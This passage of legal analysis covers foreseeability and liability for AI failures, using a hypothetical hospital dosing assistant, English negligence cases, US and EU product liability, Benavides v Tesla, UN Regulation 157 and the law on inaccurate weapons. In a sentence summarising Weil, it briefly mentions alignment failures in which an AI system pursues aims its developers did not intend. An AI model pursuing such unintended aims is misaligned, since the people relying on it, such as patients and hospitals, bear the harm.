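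The last requirement is the most useful for failure B. Tests on a representative sample would have missed it, because every label in use at the time gave the strength in milligrams per millilitre. A review prompted by the change of supplier would have had a good chance of catching it.

Rane also expects a company that publishes data on its car's difficulties with pedestrians to bear less responsibility for later accidents. This is only partly convincing, because the data would prove that the company knew of the danger, and so would help its defence only if they enabled someone else to prevent the harm. A city could use the data to keep the cars off busy streets, but they would be no use to a pedestrian crossing the road at night.

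Rane also proposes a presumption against using AI where its decisions have a significant chance of harming people, unless the developer or user can justify it. The presumption would apply to the dosing assistant even if it reduced the hospital's overdoses from 20 a year to two. The hospital could presumably rebut it with those figures, but would have to collect them first.

In failure B, the developer knows that it never tested percentage labels but not that the hospital has changed supplier, while the hospital knows about the new supplier but perhaps not about the gap in testing. Each could say that it couldn't have foreseen the overdose, although together they knew enough to prevent it. The developer's duty to give adequate instructions helps address this, because a list of the label formats it had tested would show the hospital that percentage labels weren't among them. A developer that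 supplied no such list could hardly blame the hospital for failing to notice the gap.

Singapore's highest court considered a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case about a deterministic trading program. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program.

### How broadly to describe the harm

In English and Scottish law, it has been doubtful since at least 1963 that harm is unforeseeable just because the behaviour that caused it was unpredictable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workers had opened a manhole in an Edinburgh street, put a tent over it and set paraffin warning lamps around it. While they were away on a tea break, two boys took a lamp into the tent. The lamp fell into the manhole and caused an explosion that severely burned the younger boy, who was eight.

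The Scottish courts rejected his claim. They accepted that a child might burn himself on a lamp but thought nobody could have foreseen the explosion, which happened because the paraffin had turned to vapour. The House of Lords reversed the decision. It held that burns were the kind of injury to expect when workers leave burning lamps where children can play with them, and that it didn't matter that the burns happened in an unexpected way. Lord Reid said "a known source of danger" had caused the accident.

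The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A factory worker knocked an asbestos and cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at about 800°C. No one was hurt when it fell in, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction in the cover produced steam, and the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Factories had used such covers for about twenty years without anyone discovering the danger. The court held that the employer could have foreseen a splash but not the eruption, so Doughty lost.

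Both victims suffered burns, so the results seem to depend on how the judges described what had happened. The description "a burn from hot liquid" would cover Doughty's injury, while "an explosion of paraffin vapour" would have defeated Hughes's claim. Lawyers call this the *level-of-generality problem*.

The cases are easier to reconcile if one looks at what the defendants did wrong. The Post Office workers should not have left the lamps unattended, because children might burn themselves, and a child did. The worker in *Doughty* should have taken care not to knock the cover into the bath, because it might splash someone, but it splashed no one and, as far as anyone knew, the danger had passed.

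Failure B looks much more like *Hughes*. Everyone knows that a dosing assistant might return the wrong dose, and this one did so in an unexpected way. For a case more like *Doughty*, suppose an odd character in the assistant's answer stopped an infusion pump on another ward from working. The hospital might have been careless not to check the assistant's doses, but the reason for checking them was to prevent wrong doses, not to protect the pump.

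Judges can still disagree about such descriptions. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat on its land, and the boat fell on a 14-year-old boy who was trying to repair it, paralysing him. The Court of Appeal held that the accident was unforeseeable because the council could have expected children to play on the boat, but not to jack it up and work underneath. The House of Lords took the broader view that children might meddle with the boat and get hurt. Abungu cites both *Hughes* and *Jolley* to show that British courts favour claimants on this question when the harm is personal injury.

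#### Foreseeable categories of harm

Herbosch applies the broader approach to AI, under which negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable. The categories for current systems are easy to name, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. On this view, a company that relies on AI is like anyone else who takes a risk. It is judged on whether it chose a system suited to the job and supervised it properly, which doesn't require predicting any particular output. The hospital in failure B used the assistant on labels nobody had tried it on, which looks like a poor choice even if the assistant's reasoning can't be explained.

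Herbosch concedes that the argument may fail for future "strong AI" (systems with general, human-like intelligence), because even the category of harm might then be unpredictable. In 2025, he described existing systems as limited to specific tasks, but noted that the line between them and strong AI would blur as agents took on more kinds of work. It has since blurred considerably. A general-purpose agent with access to a hospital's computers could get a dose wrong, but it could also delete records, cancel operations or order the wrong drug.

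That makes the list of foreseeable harms longer, but the harms are still familiar, because a careless clerk with the same access could cause all of them. Herbosch's concession would matter more if an agent caused a kind of injury that no human employee could cause.

The law professor Gabriel Weil took a similar position in a 2024 paper. As Abungu summarises it, some AI failures are fairly predictable, but alignment failures (where a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend) and malicious misuse are much less so. Weil wants courts to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. His proposal applies at the proximate cause stage.

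Whether courts will do this is uncertain. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how courts would decide whether an injury from AI was unforeseeable. Abungu adds that two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident, as the judges in *Jolley* did.

#### The UK taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, addresses harm that nobody caused deliberately. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome would depend largely on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how closely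 people supervised it or should have.

This leaves little room for the defence that nobody could predict the system's behaviour. The law firm takes the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own.

The exception leaves the level-of-generality problem unsolved, because a court would still have to decide how broadly to describe an act "of the kind in question". The kind could be returning a wrong dose or, more narrowly, misreading a percentage. *Hughes* favours the broader description, but it concerned the kind of injury, not the kind of act, so a defendant could argue for a narrower test here.

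The statement doesn't bind any court. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects judges to adapt existing law step by step and by analogy, so lawyers in AI cases will probably argue from older negligence cases such as *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which involved a paraffin lamp, and *Doughty v Turner*, which involved molten cyanide.

### Whether developers chose the unpredictability

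Abungu accepts that advanced AI systems are hard to predict but argues that their developers are responsible for that unpredictability. When engineers design a system, they decide which features of a problem to address and which to leave out. Abungu, following the law professor Andrew Selbst and colleagues, calls these decisions *abstraction choices*. Developers use huge neural networks because they perform better than simpler models that people can understand. They also often train systems by rewarding good results, without specifying what the system should do in every situation. A company that gains from these choices shouldn't be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

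#### The proposal

Abungu would change the law at the duty stage, which judges decide. The proposal covers only claims against developers for personal injury caused by their AI agents, and only agents that can carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision.

American states fall into three groups on this question. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm is foreseeable at this stage, so Abungu would leave their approach unchanged. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska begin with a presumption of duty but may set it aside for policy reasons, and Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security. Courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case, and Abungu would have them treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable for the purpose of duty.

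In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules a hospital's operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who required that particular error to be foreseeable could dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. Under the proposal, the claim would reach the jury, where the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that the death was too remote.

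Kentucky's experience gives some reason to worry about early dismissal. Its courts moved to a more general approach in 2013 because judges had been ending too many cases without a trial.

#### Objections

Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is inherent in the technology, and replies that building such systems is itself a choice. This is true, but the alternatives Abungu lists, such as simple decision trees and shallow neural networks, can't do most of what a language model does, so for many products the only alternative to an unpredictable system was no system.

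Greater transparency wouldn't necessarily have helped with new conditions either. A simple spreadsheet formula would fail on percentages too. Someone reading it might notice the problem, but only if they thought about percentages.

Abungu's argument applies better to the decision to let a system act in conditions where nobody has tested it. Uber could have avoided the Tempe crash by stopping night tests on roads where people might cross until the software could handle them. It didn't have to invent an interpretable neural network. The dosing assistant's developer could have made it refuse labels with unfamiliar units. Neither precaution would have meant giving up the product.

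The lawyer Dilan Esper and the law professor Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, since people can't take precautions against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the change could encourage general precautions and help injured people get compensation.

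Abungu's category also includes misuse, which makes it broader than English law seems likely to accept. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK taskforce thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developers had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for developers to be liable.

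### If something may always go wrong, is everything foreseeable?

A defendant has a good reply to all these arguments for broad categories. Anyone who uses AI knows that something may go wrong. If that knowledge is enough to make the harm foreseeable, then every AI failure is foreseeable, and negligence in effect becomes strict liability. By the same reasoning, the two paralysed men in *Roe* should have won, since every anaesthetist knows that a spinal injection can go wrong.

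The reply shows that a description of the risk can be too broad. To be useful in a negligence case, it has to give a reasonable person some idea of what to do. Here are four descriptions of failure B:

| Description of the risk | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|
| Something may go wrong | Don't use the assistant |
| The assistant may return a wrong dose | Check each dose independently |
| It may misread a label format that nobody has tested | Test new formats before use |
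| It may read 2% as 2 milligrams per millilitre | Correct this particular error |

The first description applies equally to a nurse with a calculator, so it doesn't help determine whether the hospital was careless. The hospital could have given the last description only if it had already discovered the error. It could have used the two in between to identify precautions before anyone knew how the assistant would fail.

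A court can therefore start with the precaution that the claimant says was missing, and ask whether the risks known at the time justified it. The court can then ask whether the injury was the sort of harm the precaution was meant to prevent. This is close to the Third Restatement's test for scope of liability. It also leaves the result in *Roe* unchanged, because nobody in 1947 had a reason to dye the phenol.

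The plaintiff can object that some precautions are meant to prevent almost any failure, including those nobody has thought of. A company might have a person approve every action, limit what an agent can do, or make a system stop when its input looks unfamiliar. A developer that leaves out such precautions can't defend itself by saying that nobody had thought of the failure.

To that extent the reply is right, and knowing in general that AI systems fail in new conditions does widen liability. But these precautions have drawbacks, and the law requires only reasonable precautions. The sepsis system that could decline to make a prediction sometimes left staff without one, and a hospital might reasonably decide not to accept such gaps. If the hospital took the general precautions that were reasonable, and an unknown failure still harmed a patient, the patient would have no claim in negligence.

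### Use outside the intended conditions: *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. Electrek reports that McGee dropped a phone and bent down to get it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

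The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. If so, the car was operating outside its intended conditions, but the danger would still have been familiar to a reasonable person, because drivers take their eyes off the road and some will use a feature wherever the car lets them. The NTSB had also given Tesla a specific warning in 2017. After an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers add safeguards to keep such systems within the conditions they were designed for.

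In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case*, the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee, the driver, was alone at fault. Rane says the jury found this attempt to shift the blame unconvincing, but the jurors did assign McGee about two-thirds of the responsibility while rejecting the argument that his carelessness excused Tesla altogether.

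Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July 2026 the Chamber urged the court to reject what it sees as a new duty to fit cars with "non-standard automotive features".

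The case went to the jury under product liability law, so it isn't a direct precedent on negligence, and the appeal court could still reverse it. But it suggests that a defendant will have trouble persuading a jury that use outside the intended conditions was a surprise, especially if a regulator had already warned about such use and the defendant could have prevented it in software.

### Foreseeability as a technical standard

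Engineers can't test for "reasonable foreseeability" unless someone specifies which situations it covers. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Under its general rule, an active system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". More detailed rules define what this means in particular situations.

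One of them is a slower car cutting in from the next lane. As adopted in 2020, the regulation required the system to avoid a collision if the time remaining before impact, at the current closing speed, was at least

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

when the other car entered the lane, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 stands for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. The rule also assumed that the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

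If the other car cuts in closer than that, everyone can foresee that a collision might happen, but the rule doesn't require the system to prevent it. The regulation thus separates whether a collision is foreseeable from whether the system must prevent it. People arguing about AI often confuse these two questions when they use the word "unforeseeable".

Guidance attached to the regulation counts a collision as preventable if a simulated human driver would have avoided it. This driver is a numerical version of the reasonable person in negligence law. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

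The regulation also covers pedestrians, even though it allows these systems only on roads where pedestrians are prohibited. The original version applied at speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour and required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crossed its path in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. The drafters expected people to cross where they weren't supposed to, which Uber's software in Tempe had not allowed for. The regulation didn't exist in 2018, and it wouldn't have bound Uber anyway because the United States isn't part of the agreement under which it applies.

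A court could treat a situation's presence on the list as strong evidence that a developer should have foreseen it. Its absence would be much weaker evidence that it was unforeseeable, because it may be missing either because it is extremely unlikely or because the drafters didn't think of it. The general rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions still applies to unlisted situations. A list of label formats for dosing assistants would work the same way. If it included percentages, failure B would be very hard to excuse. Otherwise, a court would still have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have thought of them.

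## Product liability for random and systematic errors

Product liability may help the ten patients in 100 million uses who still get an overdose after a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. They have no claim in negligence, but a manufacturer is liable for harm from some defects however careful it was.

### Manufacturing and design defects in American law

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, "even though all possible care was exercised" in making it. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without that change. It has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings would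 have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without them.

A flawed bottle is the classic example of a manufacturing defect. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court upheld her award because the jury could infer negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor argued that the bottler should be liable even without it. American courts later adopted his view. The injured person now needs to prove only that the bottle had a crack the others don't have and that the crack caused the injury. If every bottle is too thin, however, the claim is about design, and the parties have to argue about foreseeable risks and the cost of thicker glass, much as they would in a negligence case.

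### Is a wrong answer like a flawed bottle?

Failure A, in which the assistant returns 20 millilitres instead of 2 in about 1 of 100,000 runs, looks a lot like the exploding bottle. Nearly every answer is right, and the developer did not intend the wrong ones. One reason the Restatement's commentary gives for strict liability is that manufacturers decide how much to spend on quality control, knowing that "a predictable number of flawed products will enter the marketplace". A developer who has measured its failure rate is in the same position. A bottler couldn't avoid liability by writing into its specifications that one bottle in 100,000 may explode, so it seems odd to let a developer do so by pointing out that sampling always produces a few errors.

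The comparison with a flawed bottle is imperfect because no copy of the assistant can be identified as the flawed one. Every copy has the same weights and settings, and the copy that returned 20 will almost certainly return 2 next time. The developer also chose to use sampling. A closer comparison might be a car model in which every car's brakes fail once in 100,000 presses, which lawyers would treat as a design defect.

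Whether a failure departs from the "intended design" depends on what that phrase means. If it means the software as the developer specified it, including the weights and sampling settings, then failure A follows the design exactly, and so does failure B, in which the assistant misreads every percentage label. If it means what the developer wanted the software to achieve, a correct dose, then both failures depart from it. Neither reading supports treating random errors as manufacturing defects and systematic errors as design defects.

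Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains the problem with the broader reading. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that meets that specification hasn't malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt. But developers tend to define AI safety measures by their goals, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended. Under the broader reading, the developer would be strictly liable for every failure of a safety measure, however well designed, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". If a developer added a filter that stopped 99% of overdoses, the developer would be strictly liable for the remaining 1% and might have been legally safer without the filter.

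Geistfeld would return to what he sees as the original meaning of section 402A of the Second Restatement, the 1965 rule that spread strict product liability across the United States. On this view, a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect, and an adequate warning makes them expect some failures. A hospital that knew about the 1-in-100,000 error rate might have no reason to call such an error a malfunction, but a hospital that had heard nothing about percentage labels would have reason to call a failure involving them a malfunction. The test could therefore make liability more likely for failure B than for failure A, the reverse of what the bottle comparison suggests. One difficulty is that the warning goes to the hospital, and the patient who receives the overdose probably never sees it.

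Software can have manufacturing defects in the ordinary sense. A file of weights might be corrupted during copying, or a server might sample its answers when the developer had specified greedy decoding. In both cases, an expert could compare what the hospital received with what the developer designed.

Herbosch would go further and treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, while accepting that the old categories don't fit AI neatly. This would help patients in failure B if the training data contained no percentage labels. This approach works best where the developer had a specification for the data. If the specification called for every common label format and someone left out percentages, the data departed from the specification. Without one, a court would have to ask what data a reasonable developer would have collected, which is a question about design.

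Often the patient won't need to win this argument. For failure A, a top-p setting that removes very unlikely tokens, or a second run of each prescription, is an obvious alternative design and costs almost nothing. The classification matters most for the ten patients who are still hurt after the developer has made all such changes. They can recover damages only if a court treats the wrong answer as a manufacturing defect or applies a consumer-expectations test.

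### Design and warnings under new conditions

Failure B fits the rules on design and warnings better. A system that refuses unfamiliar units would be the alternative design, and a list of tested formats would be the warning. Both rules cover only foreseeable risks, so the argument about how broadly to describe a risk applies here too. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver's use of Autopilot on an unsuitable road did not free Tesla from liability.

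Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale. Percentage labels were already common when the hospital bought the assistant, so the later change of supplier doesn't help the developer much. A label format invented after the sale would be harder to foresee. Even then, section 10 requires a seller to warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That duty could apply once the developer received reports of overdoses.

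The patient doesn't have to explain why the model misreads percentages. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that opacity (the "black-box" problem) is a smaller obstacle than many scholars think. The design-defect test depends on outcomes, not on anyone's state of mind or how the AI made its decision. For failure B, the patient could show that the assistant gets percentage labels wrong and that a simple check on units would have prevented the overdose. That evidence would be enough whether or not anyone understood the model's inner workings.

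Abraham and Sharkey think the harder problem is choosing between one liability rule for all AI and several. They favour several, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation applying to different uses and harms. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, described product liability as one of the most promising ways to reduce AI harm, but she and Abraham later rejected treating every AI system as a product. That seems right for the hospital's assistant, where the developer sells software and the hospital provides care. A patient could bring a product claim against the developer and a negligence claim against the hospital.

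### What American courts have decided

The leading ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her design-defect claim. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design, not the expressive content of its messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

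The ruling leaves open whether a single wrong answer can be a defect. A developer might argue that "20 millilitres" is information rather than a product, and cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to give the result it was designed for might also be a product, and a dosing assistant seems much closer to a chart than to an encyclopedia.

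Congress could change the categories. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would make developers liable for defective AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill replaces the word "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce". That wording would fit a claim about training data better than one about an unlucky sampled output, because sampling happens after development is over.

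### The new EU directive

EU law avoids much of this argument because it has one test for all defects. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. A hospital that only uses the assistant isn't liable under the directive, but one that develops its own assistant counts as a manufacturer.

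The directive expressly includes software, but its preamble says that information is not a product, which gives developers an argument like the one from *Winter*. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, which only prints a number, the assistant calculates it, so a court could reasonably find the software defective.

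#### When an AI system is defective

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's *reasonably foreseeable use* and the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it. Both count against the developer in failure B, since hospitals change suppliers and the assistant's sole purpose is to read the suppliers' labels.

Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This would apply to an assistant that updated itself from nurses' corrections and learned to make errors as a result. The assistant in failure B has fixed weights, so it learned nothing after the sale. Its developer can still be liable, because the ordinary test already covers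 errors that were there from the start.

If a product is meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so is also a factor in deciding whether it is defective. Geistfeld's perfection tax could therefore arise in Europe too, although courts must weigh such a failure alongside all other relevant factors.

A known failure rate can itself be evidence of a defect. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers had an unusually high risk of failure, courts could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. A patient injured by failure A could point to the assistant's overall rate in the same way. The developer would reply that a rate of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million, is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

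The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. A court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the harm. An AI system's recommendation of a tenfold overdose for a routine prescription could qualify, even if nobody could reproduce the answer or tell whether the error was random. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

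#### The state-of-knowledge defence

Under the *development risk defence*, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that similar wording in the old directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of usual industry practice. The defence is therefore narrower than the argument that succeeded in *Roe*, where the court asked what a reasonable anaesthetist would have known.

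A developer almost certainly can't rely on the development risks defence for errors caused by sampling randomness. The closest precedent is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which more than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to show which. The English High Court held that the defence doesn't protect a producer who knows of a risk but can't tell which items are bad. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995 about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The developer of an AI system that samples its answers likewise knows, or could find out, that some of them will be wrong.

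The ten remaining patients would still have to prove that the assistant was defective. The judge in the blood case refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk, but later English judges have disagreed. If avoidability matters, a developer that has made every worthwhile improvement has a better chance of showing that its assistant isn't defective.

Distributional unpredictability can satisfy the defence, but only rarely. Failure B doesn't satisfy it, because a single run with a percentage label would have exposed the error, even though nobody thought to try one. The same reasoning could defeat the defence where a seemingly harmless change of wording causes an error, even if the developer wasn't negligent. The developer could object that nobody can test every possible input, and that a defect is discoverable only if existing knowledge gave some reason to look for it.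 That objection has some force, because running the right input reveals any repeatable error, so without some such limit the defence would be almost useless to software makers.

The defence is most likely to fit a failure caused by a condition that didn't exist yet. If the directive had applied in 2019, it might have protected the developer of a sepsis model that later gave bad warnings for COVID-19 patients, since no earlier test could have included them. But the defence also refers to knowledge during the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, and control includes the ability to supply software updates. Once hospitals had reported the problem, a developer who could update the model would have had trouble relying on the state of knowledge in 2019.

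Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't do so if the defect was caused by software, or the lack of an update needed for safety, within its control. The developer of a hosted model will rarely be able to claim that its control had ended.

#### Where and when the directive applies

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states must have their own laws in force by 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 fixed a one-day gap in the original text. The old directive still covers earlier products.

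At least four countries have passed the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having finished by the summer. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain by late summer.

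Countries may also drop the state-of-knowledge defence, within limits. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that nine countries were keeping it in their laws or drafts, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland was continuing to exclude it, so a Finnish patient could recover damages for a defect that no scientist could have discovered. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private developer and would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

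## Inaccurate and unpredictable weapons under the law on attacks

Hospitals use dosing assistants to help patients, but armies use weapons to kill and destroy. The law on attacks therefore asks whom a weapon is likely to hit. Its main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, and four of its rules matter here:

- *Distinction* (Article 51): attackers must not target civilians or use weapons that they can't direct at a specific military target.
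- *Proportionality* (Article 51): they must not launch an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions* (Article 57): they must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm.
- *Weapons review* (Article 36): a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

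The words "may be expected" resemble the foreseeability test in negligence. In *Galić* (2003), a war crimes case about the siege of Sarajevo, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Because shells and rockets scatter, courts had to apply such tests to random error long before weapons used AI.

### Rockets fired at the limit of their range

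On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the capital. Milan Martić, president of the self-proclaimed Republic of Serbian Krajina, had ordered the attacks in retaliation for a Croatian offensive. The rockets killed seven people and injured 214.

The Orkan is an unguided rocket. Each one carried 288 bomblets, each containing 420 pellets that could kill at up to ten metres. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 2007) found that the rocket's error increases with distance and reaches about 1,000 metres in any direction at the maximum range of 50 kilometres. The launchers were 47 to 51 kilometres from Zagreb.

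A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres has an area of about 314 hectares, while the bomblets from one rocket cover about two hectares. If rockets landed evenly across the circle, each would have less than a 1% chance of covering a particular point. Real rockets land more often near the middle, but a crew aiming at one building could still expect most of them to hit something else. A Serb military report listed three targets for 2 May: the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. Only the airport was hit, by a single bomblet that landed in a car park.

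Martić's lawyers argued that there were military targets in the city. The judges held that this was irrelevant because the Orkan was "incapable of hitting specific targets" at that range. They inferred from the nature of the weapon and what Martić knew of its effects that he had made civilians the object of the attack.

Nobody could have said where any one rocket would land, but anyone who knew the size of the error could have predicted that rockets fired at a crowded city would kill civilians. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes the same point in a chapter heading, "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". The knowledge that civilians would die is statistical, like the hospital's knowledge of failure A.

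The ruling depended partly on the rockets' target and firing range. The judges noted that the Orkan's main military use is against soldiers and armoured vehicles, and they based their finding on the range "in this specific instance" as well as the weapon's design. Firing the same rocket from much closer at tanks in open country might be lawful. A weapons review could therefore approve the Orkan for some uses and rule out others.

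### What a commander can do with a known spread

Engineers often describe a weapon's accuracy by its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the shots land. If the scatter follows a bell curve and is equal in all directions, the share of shots that land farther than a distance r from the aim point is

(1/2)^((r/CEP)²)

Half the shots therefore land beyond one CEP, 1 in 16 beyond two, and 1 in 512 beyond three.

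Suppose a battery plans to fire 100 shells at an ammunition depot, and houses begin 200 metres away on every side:

| CEP | Share of shells landing beyond 200 m | Expected number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 65,536 | almost none |
| 100 m | 1 in 16 | 6 |
| 200 m | 1 in 2 | 50 |

A commander who knows these figures can choose a more accurate weapon, or move the guns closer to reduce the spread. If the nearby buildings are a market rather than houses, the commander can attack at night, when the shells will scatter just as widely but hit fewer people. If the expected harm is still excessive, the commander must call off the attack.

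The CEP is a simplification. Shells usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, in a rough ellipse. The spread also changes with distance and weather, so a figure from a test range needs adjusting. These adjustments became the central problem in another case about the same war.

### The 200-metre standard

In August 1995, Croatian forces retook the Krajina region, and troops under General Ante Gotovina shelled its main town, Knin, and three smaller towns. In 2011, ICTY trial judges convicted Gotovina after examining where the shells had landed. They treated every impact within 200 metres of a military target as part of a lawful attack, and every impact farther away as a sign that the attack was indiscriminate.

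The ICTY (2012) appeal judgment reviews what three witnesses had said about accuracy:

| Witness | Weapon | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range and 5 m sideways, plus 18 to 60 m for each outside factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | 70 to 75 m in range |
| Andrew Leslie, senior UN officer in Knin | Guns and rocket launchers | First shot within 400 m is acceptable |

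Nobody had proposed the trial judges' 200-metre standard. They had rejected Leslie's figure partly because it was unclear which outside factors he had considered, but they hadn't accounted for those factors either. They had also applied the same standard to all four towns, although the towns' distances from the guns differed by up to eight kilometres. The appeal judges held that the standard had no basis in the evidence and that the trial judges had failed to explain it.

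The appeal judges then decided, by three votes to two, that the remaining evidence couldn't prove that the shelling was unlawful, and acquitted Gotovina. The margin of error they chose mattered a great deal. According to tportal's *Gotovina defence*, Gotovina's lawyers calculated that if the judges had allowed an error of 400 metres, only 13 of at least 1,205 projectiles would have fallen outside it.

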